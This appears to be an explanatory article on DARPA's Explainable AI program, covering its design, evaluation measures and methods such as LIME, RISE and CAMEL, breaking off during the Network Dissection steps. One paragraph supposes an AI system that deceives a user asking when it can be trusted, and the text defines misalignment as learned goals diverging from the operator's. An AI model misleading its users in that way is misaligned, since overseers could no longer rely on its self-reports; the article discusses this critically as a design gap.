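# DARPA's Explainable AI program (2017–2021) and its legacy for interpretability research

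## DARPA programs and machine-learning explanations

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the Explainable Artificial Intelligence program, usually shortened to XAI, from May 2017 to 2021. It paid outside research teams to build machine-learning systems that came with explanations of their outputs, so that the analysts and operators who depended on those systems could understand them and judge when to trust them. The wider research field, also called explainable AI, covers the same problem wherever people act on a model's output, for instance in lending, hiring or sentencing. Since the program ended, researchers have argued over whether such explanations accurately describe the systems and whether they help people make better decisions. DARPA has now returned to the subject. Its *AI Forge* (2026), the guide to a joint effort with the National Science Foundation and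 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, makes interpretability one of three research areas.

### How a DARPA program works

The US government founded DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and gave it the job of preventing and creating technological surprise. DARPA runs no laboratories and spends most of its money on outside teams, which it calls "performers". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), a briefing for members of Congress, put its funding at $3.5 billion for fiscal 2021. In fiscal 2020, companies did 62% of the agency's research and development and universities did 18%.

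DARPA employs about a hundred program managers, drawn from universities, companies and government, and expects each to invent programs as well as run them. They generally stay three to five years, and six at the most. In *Serving as a DARPA PM*, the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher (2021) writes that the main hurdle is a thirty-minute pitch to the agency's leaders, followed by thirty minutes of their questions. Many managers prepare with a list of questions drawn up by George Heilmeier, a DARPA director in the 1970s. The questions include who would care if the work succeeded and what mid-term and final "exams" would show that it had. Peer review is optional at DARPA, and managers in effect choose and end projects themselves, so long as the leadership agrees, whereas managers at the National Science Foundation mostly inherit existing programs and follow peer reviewers' rankings.

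Once the leaders approve the idea, the manager publishes a call for proposals, which DARPA calls a broad agency announcement. In its guide for staff, DARPA (2023) restricts these calls to research where the agency can reasonably expect proposals with varying technical approaches. A government office that wants a specific system built has to use another kind of solicitation. So a call sets out a goal and leaves the method to the bidders. Reviewers judge each proposal on its scientific merit, what it could contribute to DARPA's mission, and whether its costs are realistic.

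Several teams usually take different approaches to the same problem, and DARPA expects some of them to fail. The program manager sets milestones before the work starts, visits the teams, and can move money away from work that stalls. In an account of its own culture, DARPA (2016) gives the example of a low-cost satellite launcher that it stopped developing at the end of 2015, after tests showed that the fuel was dangerously volatile and while commercial launch firms were cutting their own costs.

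DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), fixed the program's schedule. Teams would demonstrate their systems on test problems of their own choosing for 18 months, then be compared on common problems for 30 months. The government would supply the evaluator and took no bids for that role. This was a sensible precaution, because a team that designs both an explanation and its test can easily, even in good faith, design a test that the explanation passes.

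DARPA pays for basic research, applied research and what the Pentagon calls advanced technology development, but not for the later stages, in which engineers turn a demonstration into a component and then a working system. A military service or a company has to fund those stages, and the services are not always willing. The Air Force at first resisted investing in stealth aircraft, which became one of DARPA's best-known successes. One program manager whom DARPA quotes thinks adoption may take five or ten years, longer than most managers stay. Fisher led her best-known program, an $80 million effort to build software that resists hacking, for only the first half of its four and a half years. In its archive of finished programs, DARPA warns that the people who ran them may no longer be available to answer questions.

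How often do results survive the handover? Nobody could say with confidence when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked into it. For GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), auditors examined 150 programs that DARPA had completed between fiscal 2010 and 2014, and found the agency's records of adoption too inconsistent to support an overall figure. From a random sample of ten programs they drew four conditions that helped:

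- military or commercial demand for the technology
- a link to an area in which DARPA had a lasting interest
- close work with the likely adopter
- clearly defined technical goals that the program then met

Ten cases are weak support for a general rule, though the conditions are hardly surprising. The auditors also concluded that DARPA treated adoption as a secondary priority. DARPA, by contrast, describes adoption as an essential part of every program. But the Pentagon declined to order the regular reviews of adoption plans that GAO recommended, and in June 2018, a year into the XAI program, a DARPA representative told the auditors that no further action was planned.

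In 2016, DARPA promised on its XAI web page that the program's deliverable would be a library of software toolkits, which others could refine and put to defence or commercial use after the program ended.

### What there is to explain

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. In machine learning, developers train it on examples labelled with the correct answers, such as photographs marked "truck" or "no truck", instead of writing its rules by hand. They run the examples through the program, measure how far its answers are from the labels, and adjust its internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this many times and then freeze the numbers. The trained classifier takes a new photograph and returns a score for each category, for example 0.93 for "truck" and 0.07 for "no truck".

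In a neural network, the type of model behind most of the recent progress in AI, the internal numbers are weights that connect simple units arranged in layers. A typical unit computes

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the numbers arriving from the layer before, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant. The unit multiplies, adds, and passes on the total if it is positive. Training sets the weights and the constants. There is no mystery about any single step, and a developer can print out every number in the network. The difficulty is that no one assigned the units a meaning. One may respond to round dark shapes, another to a texture, and a great many to mixtures that have no name in English. Older AI systems reasoned with rules and symbols that people could more or less read, so a printout of the steps could serve as the beginning of an explanation. A printout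 of a neural network's arithmetic explains nothing to the person waiting for an answer.

Some systems choose actions instead of classifying data. A simulated drone, for example, can learn by trying actions, receiving a score for the results, and shifting towards actions that led to higher scores. The resulting rule for which action to take in each situation is called its policy. A policy can also be a neural network, which makes it just as hard to interpret as a neural-network classifier. Policies are also harder to explain because an action may serve a later goal. A drone that turns left may be avoiding a hill now or saving battery for a return leg twenty minutes later, and an observer can't tell which from the turn alone.

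*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), by the program's psychology team, uses the usual terms local and global for two kinds of explanation. An analyst who wants to know why a classifier labelled a particular photograph a truck needs a local explanation. An officer deciding whether to field the classifier needs a global one, which describes what it generally relies on and where it fails. A set of local explanations does not necessarily provide a global one, because each covers a single case and the classifier may fail in cases nobody has examined. DARPA treated explaining individual decisions as the most basic capability and explaining the whole model's strengths and weaknesses as a more advanced one. The most advanced was letting users find and correct the model's mistakes, which DARPA doubted most machine-learning techniques of the time could support.

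An explanation can also come from either of two sources. The first is the model itself, if it is simple enough to read directly. A short decision tree is a list of yes-or-no questions ("Is it longer than six metres? Does it have more than two axles?"), and anyone can follow a case down the branches to the answer. Mueller and colleagues give the example of logistic regression, which adds up a weighted list of factors. A decision-maker can follow it and defend it to the executives who have to sign off. This works only for small models, because nobody can read a tree with fifty thousand branches.

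The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's output produced by a method added after training. Developers leave the neural network unchanged. This approach appeals to those who believe, as DARPA did in 2016, that the most accurate models are often the least explainable, because it is meant to provide explanations while keeping the network's accuracy. The drawback is that the explanation is separate from the model and can misdescribe it.

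### An explanation that convinces and misleads

In an invented example, developers train a classifier to find trucks in drone photographs. In nearly all the training photographs that contain a truck, the truck is on a road, while the photographs without trucks mostly show fields and woods. Detecting roads therefore works almost as well on these photographs as detecting trucks, and roads are easier to detect, so training produces a classifier that responds to roads. The developers then add a second program that writes a short reason for each label. They have trained it on captions that people wrote for pictures of trucks, which mention wheels. The system labels the first photograph "truck" and gives the reason "it has wheels", although the classifier was responding to the road.

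An analyst checks the photograph against the explanation that the classifier identified a truck by its wheels. The photograph does show a truck with wheels, and wheels are a reasonable feature to use. She accepts the explanation because it agrees with everything she can check. She can't see the computation inside the network, which is the one thing that would contradict it. She now has a mental model of the classifier, meaning her understanding of how it works and when it fails, in which it relies on wheels in other photographs too.

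| Photograph | What the analyst now expects | What the classifier returns |
|---|---|---|
| Truck on a road | Truck | Truck |
| Truck in a meadow | Truck | No truck |
| Empty road | No truck | Truck |

The next photograph shows a truck parked in a meadow, and the classifier returns "no truck". Under her mental model, that answer means no wheels are in view. She has two hundred photographs to get through, so she moves on. She might have looked more carefully if she had been given no explanation at all.

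Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. The explanation "it has wheels" is very plausible but not faithful at all. A faithful explanation, "there is a road underneath", would have struck the analyst as a strange way to recognise a truck, and she would have known to stop relying on the classifier away from roads.

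The example also shows why asking people whether they like an explanation cannot settle whether it is true, since their answers measure only its plausibility. Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model requires changing the input or the model, for example by painting out the road, leaving the wheels, and checking whether the score for "truck" collapses. A model that people can read directly avoids this problem because its rules are the computation, although readers may still misunderstand them. In 2026 DARPA warned that automating explanations risks producing "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and a dangerous sense of over-trust.

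### Reliance, interpretability and alignment

DARPA's stated aim in 2016 was for users to "appropriately trust" AI systems. Reliance is appropriate when users follow a system's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Trusting the system more can make reliance less appropriate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the truck classifier labels 80 of 100 photographs correctly. Without explanations, the analyst accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and catches 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Since there are only two possible labels, catching a wrong answer gives her the right one, so she ends with 88 correct. With persuasive explanations, she accepts all 80 right answers but catches only 2 of the wrong ones, and ends with 82 correct. The explanations increased her trust, in that she accepted the classifier's answer 98 times instead of 84, but they made her decisions less accurate.

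Users can also trust a system too little. A user who has seen it make one silly mistake may reject its good advice for the rest of the day, and an explanation that raised that user's trust would be an improvement. Explanations should therefore be judged by whether they help users tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones.

DARPA's 2026 guide defines interpretability as the study of how to let people understand what an AI system does, why it decides as it does, and what effects it has. It includes explanations for end users, who rely on a system's output, as well as technical work that only developers and researchers will read. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to explain a network's behaviour by finding the internal features and computations that produce it.

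Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and being able to tell whether it does. DARPA describes misalignment as an agent's learned goals diverging from what its operator intends. The truck classifier is too simple to have goals in any serious sense, but its developers had a similar problem. Training produced a classifier that differed from the one they wanted but looked the same on the examples they had, and the explanation they attached made the difference harder to notice.

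## The military case for explanation and the program's design, 2015–2017

DARPA drew up the XAI program in 2015, as Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) recount in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a retrospective by people who ran and evaluated it. The agency previously called the program Understanding Machine Intelligence, according to its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017), which sets out its spending plans for Congress. David Gunning, the program manager, published the call for proposals on 10 August 2016, briefed bidders the next day, and set a deadline of 1 November.

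The Pentagon was then pursuing its Third Offset Strategy, a plan for keeping up with new kinds of threat that relied heavily on pairing people with machines. Defense One's *New project wants AI to explain itself* (2016) linked DARPA's call to this strategy. A person working with an autonomous drone has to trust its decisions, rather than making them as the operator of a remote-controlled drone does.

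### Why DARPA wanted explanations

An older, rule-based program for diagnosing infections could list the rules it had used to identify a likely organism. DARPA argued in the call that such programs were easier to explain but too expensive to build and too brittle for the real world. Machine learning worked better because a model forms its own internal representation of the data, which is also why people can't read it. DARPA therefore described the explanation problem as partly a result of AI's success.

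The Pentagon expected to depend on more and more AI systems. DARPA concluded that users would need explanations to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their "artificially intelligent partners".

The first weak point in this argument is the suggestion that older systems had largely solved the problem. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, an article on the program's early progress, Gunning and Aha concede that those systems fell short of what users needed, since a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. Even a perfectly readable system can leave its user with no better understanding, which is a good reason to bring in psychologists, as DARPA did. This also helps explain the program's name. Gunning and Aha write that DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" partly because the teams were interested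 in how people understand explanations.

DARPA also assumed that users can't manage a system without knowing the reasons for its decisions. But people manage many things they don't understand, usually by learning from experience when those things fail. A thorough record of where a drone had succeeded and failed might serve its operator as well as any explanation of its reasoning. Experiments are needed to test this, and the call included a comparison that could help, since the evaluator would also test existing machine-learning techniques with only a basic user interface.

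### The analyst and the test operator

DARPA built the program around end users, and its call for proposals describes two. One is an intelligence analyst whose software searches large collections of video, images and text and recommends items for her attention. She has to weed out many false alarms, notice when the model's accuracy slips because the data have changed since training, and work out whether each item supports or contradicts the hypothesis she is investigating. DARPA expected explanations to help with all three tasks. It asked for test problems in which the explanation would require more than pointing at something obvious in a video.

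The other user is a test operator, who tries out a new autonomous vehicle and decides how and when to use it on later missions. Conditions in the field often differ from those the designers expected, and commanders find unplanned uses for a vehicle. The operator therefore has to judge how it will behave in untested situations. DARPA wanted explanations of the vehicle's higher-level decisions, such as why it chose one route over another, and had little interest in how it controlled its motors. The vehicles would exist only in simulation. In DARPA's slides for bidders, the operator receives the explanation in a review after the mission and then decides which future tasks to delegate to it.

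The analyst and the operator both have some time to think, and neither has to read an explanation during combat. Each then makes a decision that an evaluator can mark right or wrong, at least in a test. The analyst pursues a recommendation or drops it, and the operator delegates a task or keeps it. These are sensible cases for testing whether explanations produce appropriate reliance. They are less informative about developers, who may want to know about a fault in the model that no user would notice.

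### Three ways to get an explanation

DARPA suggested three strategies in the call, while leaving bidders free to combine them or propose something else.

With deep explanation, developers keep the neural network but change how they build or train it, so that it produces explanations or learns features people can recognise. They can vary the training data, the arrangement of layers, or the measure of error that training reduces. DARPA cited some small steps researchers had already taken, such as producing images that show what each layer of a network responds to, and matching individual units to concepts like objects in a scene.

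It also suggested borrowing a technique from automatic image captioning and training a second network to write the explanations, without identifying the features that the first network had used. In a November 2017 program update, DARPA illustrated this kind of output with a photograph of a downy woodpecker and text explaining the label by the bird's black and white coloring and the red spot on its crown. This is a good description of the species, but the network may have based its label on other features, as may the truck classifier whose explanations mentioned wheels.

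Under the heading of interpretable models, DARPA asked for techniques that learn models people can understand directly, so that the model itself serves as the explanation. Its examples included Bayesian rule lists, models of cause and effect, and grammars that describe a scene as parts within parts, much as a sentence contains phrases and words. A Bayesian rule list is a short series of if-then rules that a program learns from data. DARPA wanted to fund these techniques "even if their performance is less than optimal".

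Model induction treats a finished model as a black box. Developers feed it inputs, observe the outputs, and infer a simpler model, called a surrogate, that behaves in roughly the same way. DARPA's example was a method that Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin had published earlier in 2016. Applied to the truck classifier, it would hide different parts of one photograph, record how the score for "truck" changed, and fit a simple formula to the results. If hiding the road lowered the score most, the formula would give the road the most weight. This approach is attractive because it works on almost any model, including one whose internals the developers cannot see. But a surrogate only approximates the original, and one that fits well near a single photograph may be badly wrong about the next.

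The strategies differ in how likely an explanation is to misdescribe the model. A rule list cannot misdescribe it, because the list is itself the model. A surrogate model can be inaccurate, but anyone can check its predictions against the original's outputs. A second network trained to write explanations is the riskiest, because nothing ensures that its sentences match how the first network produced its output.

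### The chart of accuracy against explainability

DARPA presented the strategies to bidders on a chart with predictive accuracy on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal. It arranged the names of about fifteen machine-learning techniques so that explainability generally fell as accuracy rose, with deep learning high in accuracy and low in explainability, and decision trees the reverse. The program aimed to find techniques that did better on both.

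DARPA labelled explainability on the chart "notional", meaning that the positions were illustrative, not measured. They would have been hard to measure, because there was no agreed unit of explainability and accuracy depends on the task. A neural network will easily beat a short list of rules at recognising trucks in photographs, but its advantage may shrink or vanish on a table of medical records. DARPA's wording was more careful than its chart. The call describes an "inherent tension" in which the best-performing methods are "often" the least explainable. Three years later, Gunning and Aha wrote only that there "seems to be" such a tension.

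If a readable model would perform equally well, an analyst does not need a post-hoc explanation that might be false. The statistician and computer scientist Cynthia Rudin later attacked the idea of a trade-off between performance and readability on these grounds. She was also an author of the rule-list paper that DARPA cited in 2016, whose title refers to "a better stroke prediction model".

DARPA hedged by also asking for interpretable models, but in the November 2017 update it listed six of the eleven development teams under deep explanation.

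The program could have replaced the sketched chart with data, because the call instructed the evaluator to measure the accuracy of each system and the effectiveness of its explanations, and to do the same for existing techniques. But effectiveness describes what an explanation does for a user, while the explainability shown on the chart was supposed to be a property of the technique. A persuasive surrogate model could score well on effectiveness without making the underlying network any easier to understand.

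### Teams, schedule and money

DARPA told bidders to expect eight to twelve development teams, each costing between $800,000 and $2 million a year, and eventually chose eleven. Every team had to include specialists in machine learning and human-computer interaction, because DARPA wanted the model and its explanation interface to be developed together.

| Test area | Lead organisations |
|---|---|
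| Data analysis | SRI International, Raytheon BBN, University of Texas at Dallas, Texas A&M, Rutgers |
| Autonomy | Oregon State, PARC, Carnegie Mellon |
| Both | UC Berkeley, Charles River Analytics, UCLA |

A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, worked on the psychology of explanation. It had to first summarise existing theories for the developers and the evaluator within a year, then turn them into a computational model within two years that could predict how well an explanation would work. Such a model would let developers discard bad explanations before trying them on anyone. DARPA said that the government evaluator would not test the model, so the team had to check its predictions itself against the developers' results.

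The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. Gunning and Aha call it independent, though it prepared the framework for the first evaluations with the psychology team's help. During the first 18 months, the developers demonstrated their systems at two program reviews and then carried out a first evaluation, for which they chose both the test problems and the measures of success. The 30 months of common testing were to include two more evaluations, a year apart, using measures that the laboratory had worked out with the developers. Strict comparison of the approaches could therefore begin only after each team had spent a year and a half building a system for its own problem.

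The call also described cheaper tests between these evaluations. Developers could run fully automated checks as often as they liked and, perhaps once a month, test explanations on people paid through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Experiments in which people used the systems for more complex work would take place about once a year.

Most of the work was open. DARPA expected it to qualify as fundamental research and did not plan to restrict publication. The call allowed foreign researchers to take part, and the teams included members from Amsterdam, Toronto, Edinburgh and Delhi. An intelligence agency might have supplied more realistic problems, but it could hardly have let these groups publish the data.

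DARPA's budget documents give a reasonable idea of the program's cost. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) lists $11.1 million for fiscal 2017, which ended that September. The agency originally requested $23.8 million for fiscal 2018 and $22 million for fiscal 2019, but DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) lists $17.4 million and $18.8 million for those years. It also includes a request for $26.1 million for fiscal 2020. The total is about $47 million for the first three years, or roughly $73 million with the 2020 request, excluding the program's last months.

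### What counted as success

DARPA gave bidders a list of possible measures, running roughly from easiest to hardest. It described them as initial ideas, and the psychology team and the evaluator later refined them.

| Category | What the evaluator might measure |
|---|---|
| User satisfaction | How clear and useful users say the explanation is |
| Mental model | Whether users understand single decisions and the model as a whole, know its strengths and weaknesses, and can predict what it will do and how to intervene |
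| Task performance | Whether users make better decisions with the explanation |
| Trust assessment | Whether users trust the system, and go on to use it, appropriately |
| Correctability ("Extra Credit") | Whether users can identify and correct the system's errors |

Satisfaction is only one entry on the list, so a team could not succeed simply by showing that people liked its explanations. DARPA also wanted users to be able to answer questions such as "When do you succeed?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" A user who can answer those will sometimes trust a system less after reading its explanation, which is a success by DARPA's standard.

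DARPA was less careful about this in its budget documents, where it told Congress that systems must explain themselves so that developers, users and senior leaders "feel confident enough to deploy and use" them. People who want to field a system benefit from that confidence whether or not it is warranted. Reporters understood the program in much the same way. Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* described DARPA's message as being that people won't make full use of AI until they trust it not to fail. Highnam (2019), testifying to the Senate for DARPA, was closer to the call in saying that explanations would help users know "how much to trust them in various situations".

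The list does not include faithfulness as a separate measure, but some of the other measures can indirectly detect unfaithful explanations. If an explanation gives the wrong reason for a classifier's answers, users who believe it should mispredict what the classifier will do next, though whether they do depends on the test.

Suppose an analyst believes that a truck classifier relies on wheels, when it actually relies on roads. An evaluator asks her to predict its answers on 100 photographs: 48 of trucks on roads, 48 of empty fields, 2 of trucks in meadows and 2 of empty roads. She gets 96 right, and the evaluator records an excellent mental model. With 25 photographs of each kind, she would get only 50 right, though the explanation she believes is equally false in both tests. But the evaluator would choose the second set only if he already suspected that roads mattered, and he would then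 have little need for her predictions. DARPA asked for varied test problems to stop teams from tailoring their systems to them. This helps, but varied problems will not necessarily include cases where a particular false explanation leads to wrong predictions.

Checking faithfulness directly is often easier than running a user study, since painting out the road requires no volunteers. The automated checks in DARPA's call could have included tests like this, but the agency left their content open. Gunning and Aha later wrote that automatic measurement would be convenient but that the evaluator had to judge effectiveness by how explanations help people. They are right that an explanation nobody can use is worthless, but a usable explanation can still be false. The program could have required evidence of both usefulness and truth.

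Gunning seems to have wanted both. In *AI, Please Explain Yourself*, an article from AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and electronics, he explains that some government, military and medical users need to know exactly how an AI system approached a decision. Those users need faithful explanations, but no entry on the list would have given a team credit for faithfulness.

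In describing model induction in the call, DARPA suggested that developers might use reasoning and story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of what a system had done. This can be read charitably, since DARPA put the word in quotation marks and also mentioned abduction, which means inferring the most likely cause of an observation. Detectives and scientists often start with a plausible story, then look for evidence that would prove it wrong. DARPA did not ask for that second step here, so a team could follow the suggestion, produce stories that users found clear and useful, and score well on satisfaction without learning anything about the model.

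In the call, DARPA considered honest errors, such as false alarms and out-of-date models, but did not ask whether a system might hide what it was doing. This was understandable in 2016, because the program's test systems were image classifiers and simulated vehicles, and a classifier that responds to roads isn't concealing anything. The adversaries in DARPA's plans were outsiders who might interfere with a system. Still, the design depends on the assumption that the system itself won't deceive its user. A user who asks the system "When can I trust you?" will get a useful answer only if it has no reason to mislead her. If it does have a reason, her satisfaction with the answer isn't evidence that she can trust the system, and only a check on its internal computation or behaviour would help.

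DARPA funded checks on behaviour through a separate program, Assured Autonomy. DARPA's 2018 budget documents describe it as an outgrowth of XAI and list its budget for that year as $14.7 million. Its teams were to develop ways to guarantee that a learning system stays within safety limits in uncertain surroundings, without relying on anyone to believe the system's explanation of itself.

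## The explanation methods the teams built, 2017–2020

Most of the methods the XAI teams worked on explain a model after training, whichever of DARPA's three strategies they came under. Some need only the model's outputs, while others use the numbers inside a neural network. Two of the best known, LIME and Grad-CAM, came out in 2016, before the teams started work in May 2017.

### LIME: a simple model near one input

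DARPA's call gave LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) as its example of model induction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method. Funding came from the Office of Naval Research and TerraSwarm, a research centre that DARPA helped to sponsor, and none came from the XAI program.

LIME explains one output at a time, by hiding parts of the input and fitting a simple formula to the model's responses. With a photograph, it makes many copies and greys out a random selection of patches of similar pixels in each. The formula is usually a weighted sum with one weight per patch, and the best formula g is the one that minimises

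Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where z is an altered copy, f(z) is the classifier's score for it, and π(z) is a number that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original. Errors close to the original photograph therefore count for most. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues set as a hard limit on the number of patches, often ten. The patches with the largest weights are the explanation. For text, LIME removes words instead of patches.

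A model with two inputs shows how local such an explanation is. Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, and a developer wants to explain the output at the point (1, 3), which is 3. If the inputs change by small amounts a and b, the output becomes

(1 + a)(3 + b) = 3 + 3a + b + ab

The last term is tiny, so the best weighted sum near this point gives the first input a weight of 3 and the second a weight of 1. At (3, 1) the output is again 3, but the weights are 1 and 3, so the ranking is reversed. The formula that fits near (1, 3) is 3x₁ + x₂ − 3. A user who applies it at (3, 1) will get 7 instead of 3, even though the model only multiplies its two inputs.

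The result also depends on how the developer varies the input. With photographs and text, LIME only switches pieces on or off. If "off" means setting an input to zero, switching off either one makes the product zero, so both inputs get equal weight at both points. Both answers are valid, but they describe different kinds of change, and a user who sees only the weights can't tell which kind the developer chose.

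Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged other limits. No set of patches can explain a classifier that calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro", because the colour covers the whole image. If a model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no weighted sum will fit it well, though LIME can measure how bad the fit is.

They tested LIME's faithfulness on models simple enough that they knew which words each model had used, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. This was partly an easy test, because one of the two kinds of model was a weighted sum, like LIME's own explanations. In a more telling experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw LIME's explanations and 3 did afterwards, while the number who mentioned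 the snow or background rose from 12 to 25. The students had all taken a graduate course in machine learning, so the result is better evidence that LIME helps developers than that it would help DARPA's analyst.

A surrogate can also approximate the whole model. The Texas A&M team used what it called mimic learning, in which a simpler model learns to reproduce a deep network's outputs and supplies the explanations. This avoids applying a local explanation to inputs it doesn't cover, but the simpler model has to leave out much of what the deep network does.

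### RISE: hiding random parts of a picture

LIME's patches can be too crude, since their edges may not follow whatever the classifier responds to. RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) instead scores individual pixels to produce a saliency map, a heat map of their importance. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) developed it at Boston University, which was part of Berkeley's XAI team, and acknowledge partial funding from the program.

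RISE covers the picture with a random mask that darkens some areas, runs the model, and records the score for the label in question. After N masks, the importance of a pixel λ is

S(λ) ≈ (1 / (N · E[M])) · Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

Here I ⊙ Mᵢ is the picture under mask i, and Mᵢ(λ) is 1 if that mask leaves pixel λ visible and 0 if it hides it. E[M] is the share of masks that leave a given pixel visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a comparison of methods that remove parts of the input, restates the formula more simply as the model's average score over the masks that keep the pixel.

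In a hypothetical example, a picture has only four pixels, showing a road, wheels, a cab and some sky. The classifier adds 0.8 to its score for "truck" for the road and 0.1 for the wheels, and the other two pixels have no effect. Six possible masks keep exactly two pixels.

| Visible pixels | Score for "truck" |
|---|---|
| Road and wheels | 0.9 |
| Road and cab | 0.8 |
| Road and sky | 0.8 |
| Wheels and cab | 0.1 |
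| Wheels and sky | 0.1 |
| Cab and sky | 0.0 |

The road appears in the first three rows, so its importance is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.83. The wheels get 0.37, and the cab and the sky get 0.30 each. RISE has correctly identified the road as the most important region without using the classifier's internals. The sky gets 0.30 only because it shares masks with the road, so the scores are meaningful only relative to each other.

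Real pictures have too many pixels for RISE to mask each one independently, so it draws coarse masks on a seven-by-seven grid, enlarges them with soft edges, and shifts each one by a random amount. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, so explaining one label took thousands of runs of the network. Some of the maps were still noisy, but they could be informative. When a network detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, RISE traced the error to the one black sheep.

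Petsiuk and colleagues also proposed two automatic tests that can score any saliency map. For the deletion score, a program hides pixels one after another, starting with those the map ranks as most important, and plots the model's output. If the map is right, the output drops sharply early on and the area under the curve is small. For the insertion score, the program restores pixels to a blurred picture in the same order, and a larger area is better.

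In the four-pixel picture, the classifier's output starts at 0.9. Hiding the road first and the wheels second lowers it to 0.1 and then to zero, for an area of about 0.14. A map that ranked the wheels first and the road last would leave the output at 0.8 until the final step, for an area of about 0.71. The larger area would show that the "it has wheels" explanation is wrong. Petsiuk and colleagues argued for the deletion test with almost the same example, a classifier that recognises cars by the road beneath them. A correct heat map for that classifier would score worse if an evaluator compared it with a box that a person drew around the car.

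On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, RISE did better than the other methods with both networks that Petsiuk and colleagues tested. For the deeper network, its average deletion score was 0.108, against 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, and its insertion score was 0.727, against 0.694 and 0.677. The deletion test probably favours RISE somewhat, because RISE finds important pixels by darkening parts of the picture and the test checks them the same way. A photograph full of blank areas is also unlike anything in the training data. Petsiuk and colleagues noted that such changes can create false evidence, for instance when an oval region on a plain background looks like a balloon.

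### CAMEL: experiments on an agent

People rarely want an explanation in terms of pixels. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a vision system that fails to notice a pedestrian, where it may be more useful to know that the system would have detected her in brighter clothes. The paper describes CAMEL (Causal Models to Explain Learning), which Charles River Analytics built with university partners and DARPA funding.

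CAMEL's developers first choose variables that a user would understand, such as the number of enemies in part of a game map. They change one variable in the simulator, hold everything else constant, and record what the agent does. From many such experiments, they learn a separate causal model that predicts the agent's action from these variables. CAMEL then searches this model for counterfactuals, which are changes to the situation that would have led the agent to act differently, and puts them into words. In the strategy game StarCraft II, its interface could attribute an attack to the number of enemies in the top half of the map and the health of the agent's own marines.

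A decision usually has too many counterfactuals to present them all, so an explanation has to select among them. Suppose a simulated drone turns left with a hill ahead and its battery at 25%. In the experiments, it flies straight on if the developers either remove the hill or charge the battery to 60%. It may also fly straight on after a smaller change to both. Druce and colleagues compare this choice to a philosophers' puzzle about flowers that died for lack of water. The Queen of England could have watered them, but people blame the gardener. People make this judgement easily, but the team found no general way to automate it.

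The team had a more basic problem with its first agent, which played the Atari game Amidar. The player has to cover a board while avoiding enemies, and the agent seemed good at this, slipping into side streets at the last moment. But the explanations made no sense. After much debugging, the team began to suspect the agent itself. They removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, and moved the player elsewhere. Each change made the score plummet. The agent had memorised good moves for the situations it met in training, so there was no strategy to explain.

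Other learning algorithms had the same weakness to different degrees. In CoinRun, a game with many variants of its levels, the team trained agents on 10,000 variants and tested them on new ones. The algorithm behind the Amidar agent succeeded on 80% of the new variants, and another algorithm succeeded on 90%. For an officer deciding whether to field such an agent, knowing that it fails when one enemy disappears is more useful than any explanation of a single move. The team discovered that failure by experimenting on the agent, before producing a single satisfactory explanation.

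The finding changed what the team showed to users. Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a DARPA-funded interface for Amidar that concentrates on when the agent will do well. It plots two quantities as the game goes on. One is the gap between the reward that the agent's network predicted and the reward the agent went on to earn. The other is the distance from the current situation s to the most similar one in the training data:

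min ‖F(s) − F(s*)‖²

F(s) is the list of numbers in the network's second-to-last layer, and the minimum is over all stored training situations s*. An agent has probably learned something general if it predicts its reward accurately far from its training data, but it may have memorised familiar situations if it is accurate only in those. The interface also tests "what if" changes, such as moving the player, and marks each one green if the agent would still earn more than 75% of its usual reward. Computing the first quantity requires playing the game to the end, so it suits DARPA's test operator, who reviews a mission afterwards, but not someone supervising the agent live.

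### Network Dissection: naming the units

DARPA's second strategy, deep explanation, was meant to change how developers build or train a network. Berkeley's team did this with neural module networks, which Petsiuk and colleagues describe as learning to divide a question about a picture into subproblems. But the best-known deep explanation methods examine an ordinary network without changing it.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, asked which units in an image network respond to things that have names. Such networks contain convolutional units, which apply the same weights at every position in the picture. Each unit therefore returns a grid of activations, with high values wherever it finds its pattern. The method has four steps:

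1. Run the network on a collection of pictures in which people have marked 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes.
2. For each unit, find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, and outline the areas above that level.
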